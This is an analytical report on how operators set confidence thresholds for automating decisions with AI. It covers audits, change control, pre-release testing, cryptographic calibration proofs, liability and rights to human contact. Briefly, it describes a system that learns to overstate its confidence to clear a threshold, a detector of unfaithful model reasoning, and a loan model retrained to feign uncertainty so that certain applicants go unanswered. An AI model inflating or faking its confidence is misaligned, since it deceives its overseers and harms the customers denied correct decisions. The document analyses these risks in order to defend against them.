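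The case for more or less review depends on which error rate the manager uses. The right one is the error rate among the claims that a threshold change would affect, and calibrated scores provide it because they estimate the risk of each claim. Conformal risk control instead guarantees the average error rate across all claims, which is lower than the rate among the affected claims.

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, found no errors in 178 claims made by an AI system that reviews code, but advises against using that figure to let the system delete files or publish anything on its own. The error rate covers only the claims that remained after the system had dropped others, and a guarantee from one deployment doesn't carry over to the next.

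Research papers also tend to treat abstention as a drawback. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that checks whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. To keep its error guarantee, the detector abstains on 51% of cases, which they call a trade-off between robustness and usability. They write that this rate would be unacceptable in some scenarios and that practitioners might switch the detector off, and they suggest capping abstention at 10% or 30%. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) builds both a minimum coverage and a limit on errors into its method.

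There is a good technical reason for this, since a system that never answers makes no errors and researchers need some measure of usefulness to compare methods. But whether 51% is too high depends on what happens to the cases the system doesn't answer. If nobody backs up a detector, that rate leaves half of the reasoning unchecked, while an insurer with competent clerks might be right to send half of its claims to a person. An operator that borrows a 10% ceiling from a research paper has adopted a coverage target of 90% without comparing the costs.

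### Risk compensation

An operator with a better system can use the improvement to reduce errors or to reduce review. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common way of thinking about this choice, in which developers are willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. The post also warns that developers don't always choose safety measures by comparing benefits and costs. An operator that does make this tradeoff may use part of any safety improvement to automate more.

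Risk compensation is the idea that people take more risks when they feel better protected. Motorists with anti-lock brakes, for example, drove closer to the vehicle in front. The added risk is usually small compared with the benefit of the safety measure, but can sometimes outweigh it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to AI and argues that safety features can lead operators to behave more riskily. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a model of the trade-off between safety and performance, adds that harmful risk compensation can occur without competition, but competition often makes it worse.

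A better ranking of claims by risk lets the insurer lower its threshold somewhat and still make fewer errors than before. Recalibration only gives it a more accurate estimate of the risk, so each extra claim it automates in response is as likely to be wrong as it was before the correction. Automating those claims may still be justified if the old threshold was too cautious, but an insurer that bears a fifth of the harm will automate more than is justified.

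Risk compensation is hardest to defend when the apparent protection isn't real. An operator might automate more because it trusts a guarantee that doesn't apply to its cases, or scores from a system that learned to overstate its confidence to clear the threshold.

### Holding operators to a stated error rate

The opposing view is that measuring reliability restrains the operator. If the insurer promises that at most 2% of its automated decisions will be wrong and then lowers its threshold to 0.80, anyone who learns the true rate of 3.4% can show that it broke the promise. Without the promise, critics could only argue that 3.4% is too high. Rabanser and colleagues make this case alongside their warning. They hope that measures of reliability will give regulators "concrete, auditable criteria", and suggest that organisations require minimum reliability before an agent moves from a pilot to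 real use. They also want stricter requirements for systems that act without human review.

Some newer statistical work would make such promises easier to enforce. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test in real time whether a system is exceeding its promised error rate as conditions change. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) aims for a guarantee that holds at every moment for a single organisation's cases, whereas an average across many customers could hide one hospital or bank where the system does badly.

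Calibration checks can also expose an operator that misuses abstention. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny people service while the model stays accurate overall. A lender, for instance, could make its system report false uncertainty about applicants from one area and then leave their applications unanswered. Rabanser's defence combines a calibration audit with a cryptographic check that the operator ran the model it claims to have run.

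All of these uses require outsiders to know the promised rate and have some way to find out which decisions were wrong. The operator can use the same estimate in its own budget without an outside audit or a public promise. It can calculate that a threshold of 0.80 would produce 3.4% errors and decide that the savings are worth it. It can then publish only the share of claims it automates, as Allianz and Lemonade do now.

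## What can hold a threshold in place

An insurer that can predict its errors at every threshold will keep its threshold at 0.95 only if someone would notice a change or the change would cost it money. Audits, change records and tests before release make a change easier to notice. Liability makes errors more expensive, and a right to reach a person helps customers challenge wrong decisions. An operator can formally comply with any of these measures and still lower its threshold.

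### Audit samples

In an audit, people check a random sample of the cases that the system handled alone, to find errors that nobody has reported.

Suppose the insurer has promised a selective risk of 1%, and an auditor wants to know if it rises to 2%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. If r₀ is the promised error rate and r₁ the higher one, the number of claims to check is about:

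n = (1.645 × √(r₀(1 − r₀)) + 0.842 × √(r₁(1 − r₁)))² / (r₁ − r₀)²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. The auditor would need to check about 800 claims, and would expect 8 errors among them at the promised rate and 16 at the higher one. An alarm set at 13 errors would catch the rise about 81% of the time and would go off about 6% of the time when the rate had not risen.

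This number barely depends on how many claims the insurer handles, so a fixed percentage is a poor rule. British police forces, for example, must audit 1% of their face searches. For the insurer, 1% of 7,000 automated claims would be 70, which would reveal a doubled error rate only about one time in six. At $4 a review, checking 800 claims costs $3,200. That is 40% of the $8,000 the insurer saves by lowering its threshold on 10,000 claims, but only 4% of the $80,000 it would save on 100,000.

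The insurer's clerks get 2% of claims wrong, twice the error rate they would be trying to measure. If they wrongly disputed 2% of the correct decisions, they would report about 16 false errors in a sample of 800, enough to set off the alarm. A second clerk should therefore check every claim on which the first disagrees with the software, which adds only a few dozen reviews. The first clerk should also decide before seeing the software's answer, since reviewers often approve whatever the system proposes.

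The auditor should sample mostly claims just above the threshold. For each sample source, the table shows how many claims the auditor would need to check to notice a doubling of the error rate.

| Claims sampled | Error rate before | Error rate after | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All automated claims | 1.2% | 2.4% | 650 |
| Scores of 0.99 and above | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1,600 |
| Scores from 0.95 to 0.99 | 3.0% | 6.0% | 260 |

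Errors are more common just above the threshold, so an auditor can detect a change in the error rate there with a smaller sample. Inflated scores also tend to cluster there. The auditor still needs some claims from the top band, because a system can be very confident and wrong. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor weights each band's error rate by its share of automated claims.

If the auditor can see the true scores, a secretly lowered threshold is much easier to find. At a threshold of 0.80, 2,000 of the 9,000 automated claims score below 0.95, so a random sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The larger samples are needed to detect problems that leave the threshold unchanged, such as inflated scores or harder claims.

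*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) shows that even when a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate stays above zero. If an auditor finds no errors in 100 claims, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The auditor would need 299 claims without an error to bring that limit below 1%.

Lonkar's framework, which is theoretical and untested, also sets separate limits for critical details such as amounts and account numbers, so that a good average can't hide errors in them. The framework requires operators to fix the limits before they see the results. Lonkar also warns that documents from one supplier may not be independent, so 800 claims from a handful of veterinary clinics would provide less evidence than 800 from across the country.

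An operator could weaken an audit by letting the team with the coverage target draw the sample, by defining errors narrowly, or by stopping the audit when the results are bad, as U.S. Bank did with its tests. Someone outside that team, preferably a regulator or outside auditor, should draw the sample on a fixed schedule.

### Change control

Change control requires the operator to record every change to the threshold and have it approved by someone without a coverage target. The record should give the old and new settings, the date, the reason, and who requested and approved the change. It should also give the expected error rate among the added cases. For a move from 0.95 to 0.80, the insurer would have to record 11%, which is harder to approve than an average of 3.4%.

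An operator can loosen a threshold in effect without changing its value, so the operator should also record new model versions, changes to how often the system retries a case, and changes to which cases it leaves out of the count. Chatrath and colleagues use a similar rule for their test results. They require a new test run after a significant change to the agent, its tools or the kinds of cases it handles, but only a new calculation from the existing results after a change to the assumed cost of review.

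It also matters who approves threshold changes. A manager whose bonus depends on coverage will approve too many, but one who answers only for errors may escalate far too much, because they aren't responsible for the cost of reviews. The approver should answer for both that cost and the harm from errors, including harm to customers. They also need a say in staffing, which determined the alert limits at U.S. Bank.

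Change control has few drawbacks apart from staff time and delay. Delay can be a problem when there is a backlog, so the approver could agree in advance that the threshold may drop as low as 0.90 during one.

Such a record is imperfect because people write down the reasons they are willing to defend. U.S. Bank's minutes gave a misleading reason for ending its tests, and an insurer could describe a cut in review as "recalibration". An auditor can check such an entry by comparing the predicted error rate with the one found in a later sample. Publishing the settings would also let outsiders notice changes, and the Metropolitan Police's list of facial recognition thresholds shows this is practical.

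### Testing the system and its reviewers together

Audits and change records apply mainly to systems already in use. READY, the framework that Chatrath and colleagues at the company Scale AI published in September 2026, tests a threshold before release. It measures how often the system and its human reviewers together reach the right answer:

reliability = coverage × accuracy on automated cases + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' accuracy

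The researchers applied it to the 750 patient-record audits described earlier:

1. They used half of the cases to find the threshold that needed the least review while reaching an estimated reliability of 81%, five points above the 76% target.
2. They fixed that threshold and applied it to the other half.
3. The system qualified only if the lower end of its estimated reliability, at 95% confidence, was still at least 76%.

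An operator that changes the threshold after seeing the second set of results has to start again with fresh cases. Over a range of targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the five-point margin, compared with 46% without it. A threshold that just meets its target on the cases used to choose it will often miss the target on new ones.

At the 76% target, 15 of the 16 systems qualified. The table shows six of them.

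| System | Cases sent to review | Reliability, lower end | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 72.5% | Did not qualify |

Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only by sending every case to a person. Its stated confidence took only five values, so no threshold could sort its answers well enough. GLM-5.2 failed because it sent so few cases to review that it would have missed the target even with perfect reviewers.

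The researchers did not measure reviewer accuracy but assumed it was 90%. The last column gives the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify, which makes the assumption easier to check. If reviewers were right 75% of the time, only five systems would qualify at the same thresholds.

A target of 76% is also low. The best systems were right on 75.7% of the first half of the cases without any review, and the reviewers were assumed to get 90% right on their own. Sonnet 5 qualified even though it and its reviewers reached only an estimated 85.6%, less than the reviewers alone would. READY then selects the cheapest way to meet the target, so an operator that sets a low target will get a recommendation for less review.

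The insurer could run such a test for a few thousand dollars in clerks' time. It could also pass by choosing easy claims, a low target or a flattering figure for its clerks. Chatrath and colleagues propose that an independent reviewer check whether the cases represent the real work. READY does not monitor systems after release, so an operator would still need audits to notice if cases became harder.

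### Proof without revealing the model

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an outside auditor to test a company's model while the company keeps the model secret. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

They designed it to catch the misuse of abstention described earlier, in which a lender makes its model falsely uncertain about certain applicants. To show this was possible, the researchers retrained a loan model to be unsure about people under 35 with low credit scores seeking home improvement loans. The training pushed the model's confidence for these applicants towards 60%, but the model was still right about 94% of them. Overall accuracy also stayed at about 92%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the problem.

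The attack does damage the model's calibration, and Confidential Guardian looks for that damage:

1. The company commits cryptographically to one model, so it cannot swap in another during the test.
2. The auditor supplies cases with known answers, and the company proves that its scores for them came from that model.
3. The protocol groups the cases by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy.
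4. The auditor learns whether every gap is within a set limit, but nothing else about the model.

On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per loan application, so a test on 9,000 applications would take about an hour. For a larger model that estimated people's ages from photographs, the researchers put the time at 333 seconds per picture, or about 18 days for the 4,741 pictures in their test set. Language models are much larger still, so the method is not yet practical for most AI agents.

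The same test should catch false confidence, although the researchers did not try this. It measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in either direction, so a system would fail if the claims it scored at 0.95 were right only 80% of the time. But the auditor has to allow for ordinary imperfections, and with an allowance of 0.03, a system could score claims at 0.95 when they have a 92% chance of being right and still pass. Overconfidence about some customers could also cancel out underconfidence about others in the same group.

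A quietly lowered threshold would pass the test because it doesn't change any of the scores. In principle, a company could also commit to its threshold and prove that every claim it automated reached that threshold, but the published protocol doesn't include this step.

The attack became much harder to detect when the researchers removed test cases like those it had targeted. A company that supplied its own test cases could leave such cases out, so the auditor should choose the test cases. A failed test does not prove cheating, because models can become miscalibrated by accident.

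### Liability

Liability reduces the insurer's incentive to lower the threshold. Under the break-even rule, the insurer's preferred threshold rises with its share of the harm from errors, though by less as that share grows. The threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.88 when the share goes from 20% to 40%, but only from 0.93 to 0.94 when it goes from 80% to 100%.

Courts can make the insurer pay only for errors that customers discover and can prove. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, uses this idea in a model of contracts in which a company promises to pay a client if its human oversight fails. To make up for the failures that nobody can prove, the payment must be at least:

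client's loss / chance of proving the failure

If a customer loses $100 and has a 25% chance of proving it, the payment has to be $400. The table applies this to the insurer, assuming it pays nothing for errors that customers can't prove.

| Errors that customers can prove | Payment for a $100 loss | Insurer's share of the harm | Insurer's preferred threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $100 | 25% | 0.82 |
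| 25% | $200 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 50% | $100 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 25% | $400 | 100% | 0.94 |

Ordinary compensation does little to deter insurers from wrongly refusing claims, because an insurer that loses such a case may only have to pay what it already owed.

However, courts may not enforce a payment of four times the loss. In Bauer's model, courts in the United States and Austria enforce only compensation. English courts might allow more because, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, they ask whether a penalty is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted real human oversight as such an interest. The model also includes a deadlock in which courts see no interest to protect until clients pay for real oversight, and clients won't pay for it until courts enforce the penalties. If insurers stopped covering AI errors for long enough, English courts could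 fall into this deadlock and might stay in it after coverage returned.

Bauer calibrated the model from legal sources and has no data on how courts treat such clauses. Bauer also runs a compliance firm, which could gain from demand for proof of oversight. The model fits business clients that can negotiate a penalty better than it fits consumers, who usually have to accept an insurer's standard terms.

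Making errors easier to prove has the same effect as raising the payment. In February 2025, the European Commission withdrew its planned AI Liability Directive, which would have made evidence about AI errors easier to obtain. A revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. It covers defective products, so it is likely to affect companies that build AI systems more than an insurer that refuses a valid claim.

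Bauer notes that proof may get harder if the person checking a decision uses an AI tool built on the same model, because both systems may make the same mistake.

Liability costs an operator nothing if it makes no errors, but disputes are expensive. Damages set far above the harm could also lead an operator to escalate too many cases. An operator can avoid much of its liability by settling quietly with the few customers who complain, or by running the system through a company with little money.

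### Rights to reach a person

Customers are more likely to discover and challenge an error if they can talk to a person. In the EU, a chatbot cannot be a company's only contact channel, according to Inside Privacy, but consumers have no general right to insist on a person. Dutch regulators report that complaints about chatbots are rising rapidly and that the lack of human contact is one of consumers' biggest frustrations (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

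The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would create such a right. According to The Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), Article 25 would let consumers with an existing contract reach a person in customer service free of charge if other channels are not effective. It excludes investment services. The European Parliament and EU member states still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

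California's 15-minute rule for reaching a person is similar. Both rules govern how customers get from a chatbot to a person, not how confident the chatbot must be to answer. A company could set its threshold to zero and still comply, as long as dissatisfied customers could reach someone. It could also technically comply by connecting them to staff who can't change a decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally lets people ask for human intervention in automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and contest those decisions. Because people have to ask for it, the company can still choose how many decisions its system makes alone.

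These rights can still affect the threshold if staff can correct mistakes at the company's expense. If 29% of the insurer's wrongly treated customers complained, as in the Qualtrics survey, and the insurer compensated them in full, its share of the harm would rise from 20% to about 43%, and its preferred threshold from 0.78 to about 0.89. The real effect would probably be smaller, because many customers never learn that a decision was wrong.

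Other parts of the proposal could matter more for thresholds than Article 25. Article 34 would let a court or regulator require a business to provide evidence of how a practice works and affects consumers, and a refusal could count against the business. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a business up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Article 26 comes closest to regulating a threshold directly. It covers AI agents that make purchases for consumers. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that users would have to choose how much the agent may do alone. They could confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a certain price), or none, and could change their choice at any time. If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a purchase, the agent would always have to ask first.

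This would give the decision to the consumer, who pays for a bad purchase, instead of a company that bears little of the loss. The limit would depend on price or similar criteria, not the agent's confidence, and a consumer tired of prompts could still turn them all off. Article 26 also excludes financial services.
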